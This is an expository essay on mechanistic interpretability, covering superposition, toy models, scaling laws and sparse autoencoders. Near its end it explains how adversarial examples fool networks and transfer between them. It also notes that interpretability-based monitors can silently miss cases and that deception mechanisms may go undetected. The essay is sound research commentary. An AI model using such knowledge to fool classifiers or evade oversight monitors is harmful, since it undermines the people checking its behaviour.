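# Are we close to a theory of what happens inside neural networks?

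## What would count as a theory of a network's internals

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input numbers might represent the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and the output numbers might represent the object in the photograph or the next word. Neural networks write chatbots' replies, recognise faces and predict the shapes of proteins. Programmers design the training process, but they don't write the method a network uses to do these tasks, which develops during training. People can therefore read every number in a working network without knowing how it works. Researchers in a growing field are trying to find out, and they disagree about whether a general theory is near, decades away or impossible.

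### Layers, weights and training

A network consists of layers, and each layer contains many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a fixed number called a weight, with a separate weight for each input. It then adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule passes positive totals on unchanged and replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose a neuron receives 3 and 1, and its weights are 0.5 and −2. The total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the neuron passes on 0. If the second input drops to 0, the total becomes 1.5 and the neuron passes on 1.5. The numbers that neurons pass on are the network's activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Without the rule applied to each total, any stack of layers would reduce to a single round of multiplying and adding, and textbook algebra would be enough to analyse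 the network.

Training sets the weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into it: an architecture (the plan of the layers), a set of data, an objective that scores how badly the network does on the data, and a learning rule. "Deep learning" is the usual name for training networks with many layers. The standard learning rule is gradient descent:

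θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

θ is the list of all the weights, L is the score to reduce (the "loss"), and t counts the steps. The gradient ∇L is, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. The rule moves each weight a small amount in the opposite direction, and the learning rate, η, sets how far. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and η is 0.01, the next value is 0.48. Training starts from random weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, is trained to predict the next word of a text. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that such models have billions or even trillions of weights and make trillions of predictions during training.

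Researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient at every training step, and they have the equation that governs the changes. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity, because the effect of each weight depends on the others and nobody has found a simple description of the data. Quanta Magazine compares the available measurements to a perfect map of a person's brain plus an electrode on each neuron, and adds that they are not an explanation. Anyone who has the weights can run the network to find out what it will do with a given input, but that doesn't explain the result or show what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried.

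Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to do addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the network used a Fourier transform, which re-expresses numbers as combinations of waves. Although all the weights were visible from the start, researchers understood this only in retrospect, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

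This kind of work is called mechanistic interpretability. It tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the parts and steps of its internal computation. Besides reading a network's internals, researchers can change a weight, or record some activations while a model processes one prompt and insert them while it processes another, to see how the output changes. The results are often messy. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which strong evidence placed a concept in one part of a model, yet researchers could alter the model's knowledge of it by changing a different part. In other cases, when researchers switched off one component, others took over its function.

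### Description, law and theory

The history of anatomy gives a sense of what is missing. An anatomical drawing describes a particular case, and it can be accurate in every detail without showing what the parts do. In 1543 the anatomist Andreas Vesalius published drawings of the human body, including the heart, that were more accurate than any before them. Physicians who owned the book could study the heart's chambers and valves, but for decades most of them still believed that the liver made fresh blood and the body used it up. William Harvey didn't publish his case that the heart keeps pumping the same blood around the body until 1628.

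Johannes Kepler's third law, of 1619, is a different kind of achievement, an empirical law. Such a law is a regularity that holds across many measured cases whether or not anyone can explain it, and Kepler had no correct explanation for his. Under the third law, T² is proportional to a³, where T is the time a planet takes to circle the sun and a is its average distance from the sun. Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the earth is and takes 11.86 years to go round, and 5.2³ and 11.86² are both about 141.

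Isaac Newton supplied one in 1687. On his account the sun, of mass M, pulls a planet of mass m at distance r with a force GMm/r², where G is a constant. A body moving in a circle at speed v needs an inward force of mv²/r to stay on it. If gravity provides that force, the two expressions are equal, and v² = GM/r. The planet covers the circumference 2πr in time T, so v = 2πr/T, and substituting gives

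T² = (4π²/GM) r³

which is Kepler's law for a circular orbit. (Ellipses take more work and give the same result.) The derivation also goes beyond Kepler. Put Jupiter's mass in place of the sun's, and the formula covers Jupiter's moons. Since the planets must pull on one another too, it follows that Kepler's law can be only approximately true. A theory in this sense explains many cases from a few principles and reaches cases that played no part in building it.

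The line between law and theory is relative. In a table comparing deep learning with physics, Simon and colleagues list Newton's laws alongside Kepler's as simple empirical laws. That is defensible, because Newton could not say why gravity weakens with the square of distance. But his account is still a theory relative to the laws it explains, such as Kepler's.

Research on networks has examples of the first two achievements. The best-known empirical laws are the scaling laws, which describe how a network's error falls smoothly as its size and training data grow. The clock-arithmetic result describes a single case, though more deeply than a drawing does. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a mechanistic explanation shows how a regularity arises from the causal organisation of parts, and that biologists, physicists and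 economists all use such explanations. Harvey's explanation was mechanistic and held for every human heart, but a mechanism worked out in one small network may hold only for that network.

Even a single case can be hard to explain correctly. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained in 2023 how small networks carry out group operations, a family of algebraic tasks that includes clock arithmetic. Another team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. A third team then found both incomplete and gave a broader explanation that incorporated them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take this to show that careful reverse engineering yields the best explanation that current evidence supports, and that several rival explanations may still fit all the observations.

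### Four tests

A theory of network internals should hold across many networks, predict new cases, follow from more basic facts, and come with stated limits. Researchers have proposed similar criteria for their own work.

Generality is the most obvious of the four and the easiest to fake, since a list of a thousand separate explanations also covers a thousand networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a measure that a mere list would fail. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, they define its "co-explanation" as

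log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E) ) ]

The numerator is the probability that E gives to all the observations together, and the denominator is the product of the probabilities it gives to each one separately. Suppose E gives each of two networks an even chance of containing some structure, but implies that either both have it or neither does. If both turn out to have it, the joint probability is 1/2 and the product is 1/4. The ratio is 2, which is one bit in base-2 logarithms. A list of unrelated explanations scores zero, because under such a list, observing one network gives no information about the next.

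Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two measures of how well an explanation predicts data. Accuracy is the probability it gives to the data available when someone devised it, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that came later. Machine-learning researchers make the same distinction when they train a network on one set of examples and test it on another. Newton's theory of gravity passed a famous test of fruitfulness in 1846, when astronomers found Neptune close to where calculations from the irregular motion of Uranus had put it.

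The third test is what an explanation is based on. Simon and colleagues want the theory they propose to follow logically from the basic facts about a network, which are its architecture, data, objective and learning rule. Any interim assumption about weights or performance should eventually be explained too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for something weaker, that an explanation appeal to general laws. They illustrate the difference between a law and an accident with two statements, that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure and that all members of a certain school board in 1964 were bald. Both may be true, but only the first supports a claim about a new case. Many of the patterns that interpretability researchers have found across networks could be either laws or accidents, as far as anyone can show.

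Finally, a theory should include a statement of where it stops working. Physics students learn that Newton's theory fails for very strong gravity and for speeds near that of light when they learn its equations. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture elsewhere. Such limits are most useful when theorists state them in advance, because if they can set the limits afterwards to exclude whatever the theory got wrong, no failure can count against it.

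A theory of network internals could have few formulas but clear consequences, and still pass all four tests. Simon and colleagues do require a mathematical form for "learning mechanics", their name for a physics-like theory of how networks train. But they compare mechanistic interpretability to biology, which has broad theories that use little mathematics. Charles Darwin set out natural selection in 1859 almost without equations. It applies to every organism and follows from simpler facts, namely that offspring vary, that they inherit traits, and that more are born than can survive. It also led to predictions. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a spur almost thirty centimetres long, and inferred that a moth with a tongue that long must live there. Entomologists described the moth in 1903.

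### A strange science

In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call interpretability "the strange science" because its researchers study abstract structures by experiment. Natural sciences such as physics, biology and geology study physical things by observation and experiment, while formal sciences such as algebra study abstract structures by proof. A trained network is an artificial object and a fully specified mathematical function, but researchers mostly do not prove theorems about it. They form a conjecture, intervene on the network and check whether the conjecture holds.

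Researchers who study neural networks can measure exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and alter any quantity at any point, but they lack knowledge at the right level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of the algorithm. Researchers know essentially everything about a network's implementation, which is a long series of matrix multiplications, but they are still looking for the algorithm. The variables in which it would make sense are usually not single neurons or weights, so researchers have to posit them and then look for evidence, as physicists did with subatomic particles. Natural scientists look for a formalism to fit the phenomena, while these researchers already have the formalism and are looking for the phenomena in it.

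People have long known some systems' rules completely without understanding the results, so the case of neural networks may not be so strange. Physicists have had the equations of fluid flow since the nineteenth century and still study turbulence by experiment. Barez and colleagues also note that, in practice, people outside the company that runs a model often cannot see its activations at all. A theory would have to add a shorter description of the network that keeps what matters, which depends partly on the purpose. More precise measurement would not help, because measurements made with full access are already exact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. A rough account may be enough for steering a model, while a guarantee of safety needs a finer one.

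The two papers are also in tension. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for step-by-step causal accounts of a model, which they contrast with explanations by general law. Yet when they compare four of the field's methods, they count the appeal to general principles as a virtue, and report that current methods often neglect it, along with simplicity and the unification of separate findings. By their definition, the field's standard product is an explanation of how one model does something, so generality and derivation have to come from further work.

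### Where the field says it stands

In two large reviews, researchers assess their own field's progress. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled the first in January 2025 from the views of 29 authors. In it, Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. This definition is broad, since an engineer might achieve a practical goal without a theory. Even so, they judge that the field still needs to make considerable progress to meet most of its aims.

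Sharkey and colleagues also make more specific complaints that bear on the four tests. Nearly all the research had been on three families of models, one for images and two for text, and whether the findings apply to others was "a somewhat open question". The methods for dividing a network into parts lacked solid theoretical foundations. Several mathematical theories address why networks perform well on data they were not trained on, but these had either produced nothing that interpretability researchers could easily use or had not been connected to their work. This is a failure of derivation, and Sharkey and colleagues consider fixing it one of the more promising ways forward.

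Barez and colleagues (2026) credit the field with substantial progress in extracting interpretable features, tracing the components behind particular tasks and making targeted changes to behaviour. But they also describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Current methods leave many behaviours without a full explanation, often fail on inputs unlike those used to develop them, and are hard to apply to the largest models. Most of these methods come from work on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, though some have since worked on other architectures with varying success. The field has no standard way to evaluate an explanation. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state what fraction of a network they examined and, if they found no mechanism for deception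 in those parts, report that rather than claim that none exists.

They call the shortcomings open challenges rather than fundamental barriers because people are working on them, which is more a reason for hope than a finding. The two reviews are also not fully independent, since Stella Biderman and Mor Geva co-wrote both. The reviews' agreement is still informative because it comes from people with strong professional reasons to think well of the field. Williams and colleagues observe that many still call the field "pre-paradigmatic".

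The difficulty extends to basic vocabulary. Most current methods are designed to find a network's "features", roughly the properties of the input that the network represents. Sharkey and colleagues could not point to a satisfactory formal definition of a feature, and Barez and colleagues report that researchers still use the word inconsistently.

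## Features as directions in activation space

Some neurons respond to one recognisable property of the input. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, certain neurons respond to curves. If every neuron were like this, researchers could find a network's features by labelling its neurons one at a time, and could read the activations as a list of what was present. But many others in the same network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The label "cat or car" may be accurate, but it doesn't explain how later layers use the neuron's activation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observed that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. The team, mostly from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also proposed an explanation that is probably the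 nearest thing mechanistic interpretability has to a theory of its own.

### More directions than dimensions

The explanation joins two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature by a direction in activation space. If feature i has direction wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the activations h at that layer are a sum:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

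Each neuron corresponds to one axis of the space, but a feature's direction need not lie along an axis. Early evidence that features are directions came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Researchers found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction. Elhage and colleagues also expected directions because a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which lets it pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step. A feature stored in a more complicated way would take several layers to extract.

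The superposition hypothesis is the further claim that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In a space of m dimensions, at most m directions can all be at right angles, but the number that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. A network could therefore give each of a very large number of features its own direction, with some overlap between them. Since so many directions can't all lie along the neurons' axes, many neurons would receive contributions from several features and so appear polysemantic.

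Polysemantic neurons could have causes other than superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-neuron layer with two features whose directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions don't overlap and the layer has no more features than dimensions. Polysemantic neurons also appear in models with capacity to spare. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model, so polysemantic neurons alone are weak evidence for superposition.

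### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out whether training ever produces superposition. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each of which stands for the strength of one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, and then recover them:

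h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the overlap wᵢ · wⱼ, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. The biases b are adjustable constants, and ReLU is the rule that replaces negative totals with zero. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ, the importance of feature i, sets how much an error on that feature costs.

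With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represents depends on sparsity. When the inputs are dense, the network places the two most important features at right angles and ignores the other three. At 80% sparsity it represents four features in two pairs, and the features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90% it represents all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon.

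The pentagon's arithmetic shows how this can work. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. The others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.809. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, then

WᵀWx = (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309)

The ReLU sets the two negative entries to zero. A bias of −0.309 on every feature lowers the two small positive entries to zero as well, so the output is (0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0). This removes the interference but also almost a third of the feature's strength. Longer vectors can restore the full strength for one input value. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, a feature at full strength comes out at exactly 1, but a feature at half strength comes out at 0.276 instead of 0.5.

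The network can fail when two features are active together. With unit vectors and the bias of −0.309, it perfectly recovers features 1 and 2, which are neighbours. Features 1 and 3 partly cancel, so the output contains neither and instead shows feature 2, which was absent, at a strength of 0.309. How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. At 90% sparsity, about 33% of inputs have exactly one active feature and 8% have two or more. At 99% sparsity, the figures are about 4.8% and 0.1%, so inputs with two or more active features become rare even relative to those with only one.

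Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss of a linear version of the network behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second adds a penalty for every overlap, whatever its sign. With the ReLU, and one feature active at strength 1, the penalty for an overlap becomes Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)², which is zero when the overlap is negative or the bias cancels it. This is why the pentagon is such a good arrangement. Shi and colleagues show that the squared overlaps of five unit vectors in a plane, counted in both orders, sum to at least 7.5. The pentagon reaches that minimum, and about 6.5 of the 7.5 comes from negative overlaps, whose penalty the ReLU removes.

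An even smaller case has two features and a single dimension to store them in. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. If the network stores one and drops the other, its expected squared error is p. If it stores them as +1 and −1, it gets both wrong when both are active and makes no other errors, so its expected squared error is 2p². Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error when p is below one half. Elhage and colleagues calculated similar losses for a version in which the features differ in importance. Their theory predicted sharp boundaries between ignoring a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it a dimension of its own. Trained networks switched between these options at roughly the predicted boundaries.

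The toy model does well on the test of derivation, but Elhage and colleagues thought its geometric figures might be partly peculiar to their set-up, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The model also can't support the linear representation hypothesis because, as *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) points out, it assumes the hypothesis. The list of features is given in advance, and h = Wx is linear by construction.

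There is less evidence from trained language models. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2023 that single neurons in early layers respond to both a compound word and unrelated word sequences, while a sum of three such neurons' activations can identify one compound almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues note that this fits superposition but doesn't show that the models have more features than neurons, and that the 2023 study didn't try to count the features.

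### Storing a feature and using it

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that activations are a sum of feature directions from the claim that a linear map can read each feature back from that sum. The first doesn't imply the second, and the second requires a much wider layer. According to Shi and colleagues, the width needed for a single linear map to recover every combination of k active features grows almost as k². With a slower method that searches for the sparsest set of features that explains the activations, the width grows only as k, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, fifty simultaneously active features would need a width of about 2,500 with the linear map and fifty with the search. The next layer of a network can't run such a search, so the width it needs may be closer to the first figure, though it also has a nonlinearity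 and can tolerate errors.

A layer of width m can represent a number of features exponential in m, but computing with features is harder than representing them. Adler and Shavit considered networks of fixed depth and precision that must be able to compute any task from certain families, such as lists of "both A and B" conditions. The number of outputs for these networks can't exceed the order of m²/log m. This bound applies to whole families of tasks, and a particular task may need much less width.

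Researchers have disputed whether training finds such computations. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU rule separately to each of 100 features. It outperformed a network that computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which they took as a sign that neurons were handling more than one feature. Bhagat and colleagues showed in 2026 that the set-up had mixed the features into one another's targets, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Later that year Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing and changed the loss to penalize large errors more heavily. Under a fourth-power loss, the network did share its neurons, with 5 to 7 neurons per feature and 10 to 12 features per neuron. Shi and colleagues, who recount the exchange, conclude that the training objective affects which solution the network learns. A theory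 of superposition would therefore have to account for the objective as well as the sparsity of the data.

### From overlaps to scaling laws

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) extend the toy model to try to explain the scaling laws, specifically how the loss falls as the width m grows. They assume that there are many more features than dimensions, and that some features are more common than others. In their main experiments, the i-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to 1/i^α. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow this pattern with α close to 1.

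If superposition is weak, the network represents roughly the m most common features and drops the others. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1, that total is proportional to 1/m^(α−1). The exponent therefore depends on the data, and the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

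Under strong superposition every feature has a direction, and the loss comes from overlaps. When many vectors spread out evenly in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. Squared error is proportional to squared overlap, so the loss falls as 1/m, and doubling the width halves it. If frequencies fall off very steeply, the rarest features end up crowded together and dominate the loss. Liu and colleagues combine the two cases in one rule, in which the loss falls as 1/m^(αₘ) with

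αₘ ≈ max{1, 2(α − 1)}

The exponent is 1 for α between 1 and 1.5. They present the rule as an observation about trained toy models, with heuristic arguments for its two ends, not a full derivation. They also had to alter the training rule to push vectors towards length 1 so that it would reliably produce strong superposition. Language models are trained without this change, and the theory doesn't explain why they should be in the strong regime.

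To apply the result to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token, a word or fragment of a word, as one feature. In four families of open models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion weights, they examined the final matrix, which turns activations into a score for every next token. The average squared overlap between its rows fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the loss as C/m^(αₘ) plus a constant for the part that doesn't depend on size, and found αₘ = 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a set of models whose scaling DeepMind published in 2022, they inferred αₘ = 0.88 ± 0.06 from the known relation between loss and total size.

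A formula built on pentagons and their larger relatives comes within about a tenth of a number measured on real language models. That is impressive, but the predicted value of 1 lies outside both margins of error. Randomly chosen vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so finding this overlap in language models doesn't show that training arranged the vectors in any special way. The analysis covers only the final matrix and leaves out the layers where most of the computation happens. To connect it with the total loss, Liu and colleagues suppose that the error from those layers shrinks at a similar rate. They also mention a rival model that derives 1/m from averaging over many noisy parts, though they think it applies mainly to networks with excess capacity. Shi and colleagues suggest also testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature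 statistics change.

Liu and colleagues had taken strong superposition to mean that every feature gets a direction. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found that this holds only above a critical width. They trained toy networks with 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of them active at a time. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and one with directions of almost zero length, although nothing distinguished the features beforehand. As the width grew, features moved from the second group to the first until the second was empty.

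Their explanation compares two costs. Leaving a feature out costs an amount that doesn't depend on width. With E active features on average out of n, the cost of including it is proportional to

(E²/nm) log(n/E)

which falls as the network widens. The two costs are comparable when m is of the order of E log(n/E). With 50 active features out of 10,000, that is about 265, give or take a constant factor. Below the critical width the loss hardly responds to width, and above it the 1/m law takes over. The revision changes another result too. Liu and colleagues had reported a loss roughly proportional to the number of active features, whereas Guo and colleagues derive something close to its square in the wide regime. The 1/m law now has a stated limit, which is one of the things a theory needs, and trained toy networks confirm it. It remains to be seen whether the transition occurs in language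 models.

### Recovering the directions

In a toy model the features are known from the start. In a real network researchers have only the activations h and must work back to the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, wider network that attempts this. It turns h into a long list of numbers z and then rebuilds h from the list:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Training adjusts the matrices U and D and the constants b and c to reduce

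|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in z, with weight λ, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few columns of D. Researchers call the entries of z "latents" and the columns of D a "dictionary". If the theory is right and training succeeds, the columns should match the network's own feature directions, and each latent should be active when its feature is present.

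The mathematics draws on decades of work on sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues recount, but the toy model gave people a reason to try it on language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, credits the toy model with triggering the effort. Anthropic soon trained a dictionary with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were ever active, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Many latents had recognisable meanings, and some affected behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

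These numbers are dictionary sizes that researchers chose, not counts of the features in a model. Lieberum and colleagues, who released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, warned that 30 million latents wouldn't prove that there were 30 million features. Other researchers break up the weights instead of the activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests one such method on the toy model, where the right answer is known.

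### Units that change with the settings

A wider dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones. For example, a single latent for apostrophes becomes several, each for a different context. The narrower latents might reveal finer structure in the model, but they might also be a by-product of the method. Makelov and colleagues tested the second possibility on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two. An autoencoder can therefore split a feature that has no finer structure.

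The penalty on activity causes a related fault. Imagine one latent for "begins with S" and another for the word "short". A faithful dictionary would activate both on "short" and pay for both. A cheaper dictionary builds the direction for "begins with S" into the latent for "short" and leaves the general latent silent there. Chanin and colleagues, who call this absorption, worked out the saving for a simple case. Let p₁ be the fraction of inputs with only the general feature and p₂ the fraction with both. If δ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the general direction that has moved into the specific latent, the reconstruction is perfect for every δ and the expected penalty is

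p₁ + p₂(2 − δ)

which is lowest when δ = 1 and absorption is complete. They also found a case in Gemma 2. A latent that usually detected words beginning with S stayed silent on "short", and a latent for the word itself carried the information. Across many dictionaries, average rates of absorption reached about 35%, although the figure depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand and covers only first letters. The consequence for anyone monitoring a model is unpleasant. A latent may look perfectly accurate in every example where it is active and still miss a third of the cases that matter.

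Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption by training dictionaries in nested stages, so that the first few latents had to reconstruct the activations without the more specialized latents that came later. This cut the measured absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained variance by two percentage points. But the nesting builds a hierarchy into the dictionary in advance, and the design did no better than others on board-game models, where researchers know the true features.

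Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data can also learn different latents if they start from different random weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that only about 30% of the latents in a 131,000-latent dictionary for Llama 3 8B reappeared under another random seed. The overlap depends on the autoencoder's design and on the rule for matching latents. Leask and colleagues compared two much smaller dictionaries and found that 94% of the latents in one had a close counterpart in the other.

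Leask and colleagues asked a more basic question, whether there is a single correct set of units, which would have to be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. When they added latents from a large dictionary to a smaller one for the same activations, the smaller dictionary's error fell by about 10%, so it had been incomplete. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the directions of another dictionary. With about four active components for each direction, it explained 55% of their variance. A latent for Einstein split into components such as "scientist" and "Germany", so large dictionaries contain compounds of simpler units.

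Defenders of the theory have replied that the latents can vary between training runs even if what they describe stays the same. In 2026 Gerasimov and colleagues reported that the latents which recur across seeds carry most of the useful information. Those that don't recur have weak effects and tend to lie in the same low-dimensional regions from one run to the next. This answers much of the objection, but it also means that some individual latents are arbitrary, and people had been labelling individual latents. Shi and colleagues defend the theory more broadly, arguing that the failures count against the assumptions needed to recover features and don't refute superposition. That is logically right, but it makes the theory harder to test on real networks, because a failed recovery can always be the fault of the method.

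Some apparent successes are also less secure than they looked. In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose directions stayed close to their random starting values. Researchers often grade a dictionary by how well a language model can predict when a latent will be active from a written description of it. The trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the nearly random one 0.87. In a more demanding test, Makelov and colleagues edited latents to change a model's answer on a particular language task, and a dictionary with random directions did markedly worse than a trained one.

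Sparse autoencoders have also had discouraging results in practice. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published a comparison of ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests. One detector was an ordinary linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples, and the others used the latents of sparse autoencoders. The ordinary probe did better, particularly on kinds of request absent from its training data, and the team said it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the amount, balance and quality of the labels and also found that simple probes did better on average.

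Kenny Peng and colleagues, among others, answered that sparse autoencoders are for discovering concepts nobody has thought to name, which a probe can't do because it needs labels first. This is a fair point, but accepting it means giving up the hope that a dictionary would list everything a model represents. The DeepMind result is also a problem for dictionaries but not for the linear representation hypothesis. The team's best detector of harmful intent was a linear probe, which is a direction in activation space. Its success was evidence that the information lies along a direction that the dictionaries had failed to isolate.

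### Weekdays on a circle

Other evidence challenges the idea that one direction is always the right unit. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. Months form a circle too. This arrangement suits questions such as what day comes two days after Saturday, where the count wraps around from Sunday to Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, when the researchers replaced only the part of the activations in the circle's plane, the answers changed almost as much as when they replaced the whole layer. This shows that the plane carries the relevant information, but not that the models calculate the answer by moving around the circle. GPT-2 also has clean circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly.

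A sparse autoencoder can't represent a circle with a single latent, so it covers the curve with several, much as short straight lines can approximate a circle. Engels and colleagues concluded that some features are two-dimensional. Prieto and colleagues offered a different interpretation in 2026. The features in the original toy model were independent, but months are correlated, since texts about January also tend to mention February. When twelve correlated one-dimensional features share a narrow layer, they form a similar circle, so the circle of months may be one two-dimensional feature or twelve one-dimensional ones.

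The choice depends partly on what "feature" means, which Elhage and colleagues never claimed to have settled. They considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would admit arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They considered limiting the term to properties that people understand, but that would exclude any unknown chemical structure that a network might represent when predicting the shapes of proteins. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. This definition also makes a network's features depend on what larger networks would do, and assumes that features recur across models. It doesn't settle the question of the months, because a larger network might devote twelve neurons to them or go on using a plane.

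Activations may also contain structure that no list of sparse features captures. Engels and colleagues measured how the error of sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 falls as dictionaries grow, and their fitted curve levels off with 18.6% of the variance unexplained. That figure is an extrapolation and may reflect flaws in training. Variance may also be the wrong thing to explain, because a part of the activations that varies a lot may have little influence on the output. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues chose directions by their effect on the words a model is likely to produce. These directions accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance in the concepts they studied. Yet when the researchers swapped that part for the corresponding part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. Nobody outside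 the company has repeated the experiment, which used its private models. If the result is confirmed, it supports treating directions as units but casts doubt on the objective that sparse autoencoders use to find them.

### Predictions and later explanations

Researchers knew about polysemantic neurons and the arithmetic of word vectors before 2022, and the theory was designed to explain them. The theory's fit to Chinchilla also came three years after DeepMind published the relation between loss and model size. These explanations are useful, but they don't show that the theory works for cases it wasn't built on.

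A better candidate is the success of sparse dictionaries in language models. If features are sparse directions that outnumber neurons, a method that looks for such directions should find meaningful ones, and in 2023 two teams reported that it did. The expectation came before the result, which was far from certain. But the theory also implied that a good method would recover the model's own directions, not just latents with plausible descriptions. The differences between dictionaries trained with different seeds and sizes suggest that this hasn't happened.

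The theory has been most successful at explaining adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network err. Overlapping directions could explain them, because tiny changes along many features can add up to a large false signal on one. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Adversarial examples were known before the theory, but Stevinson and colleagues tested some of its further implications in 2026. In small networks with as many dimensions as classes, the learned directions no longer overlapped, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Attacks also transferred between separately trained networks when their directions had similar geometry, and the success rate rose from 5% to 98% as the data forced the geometries to agree. The evidence from larger networks conflicts. Gorton and Lewis found signs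 of less superposition in more robust image classifiers, while Bereska and colleagues found that the effective number of features can rise with robustness.

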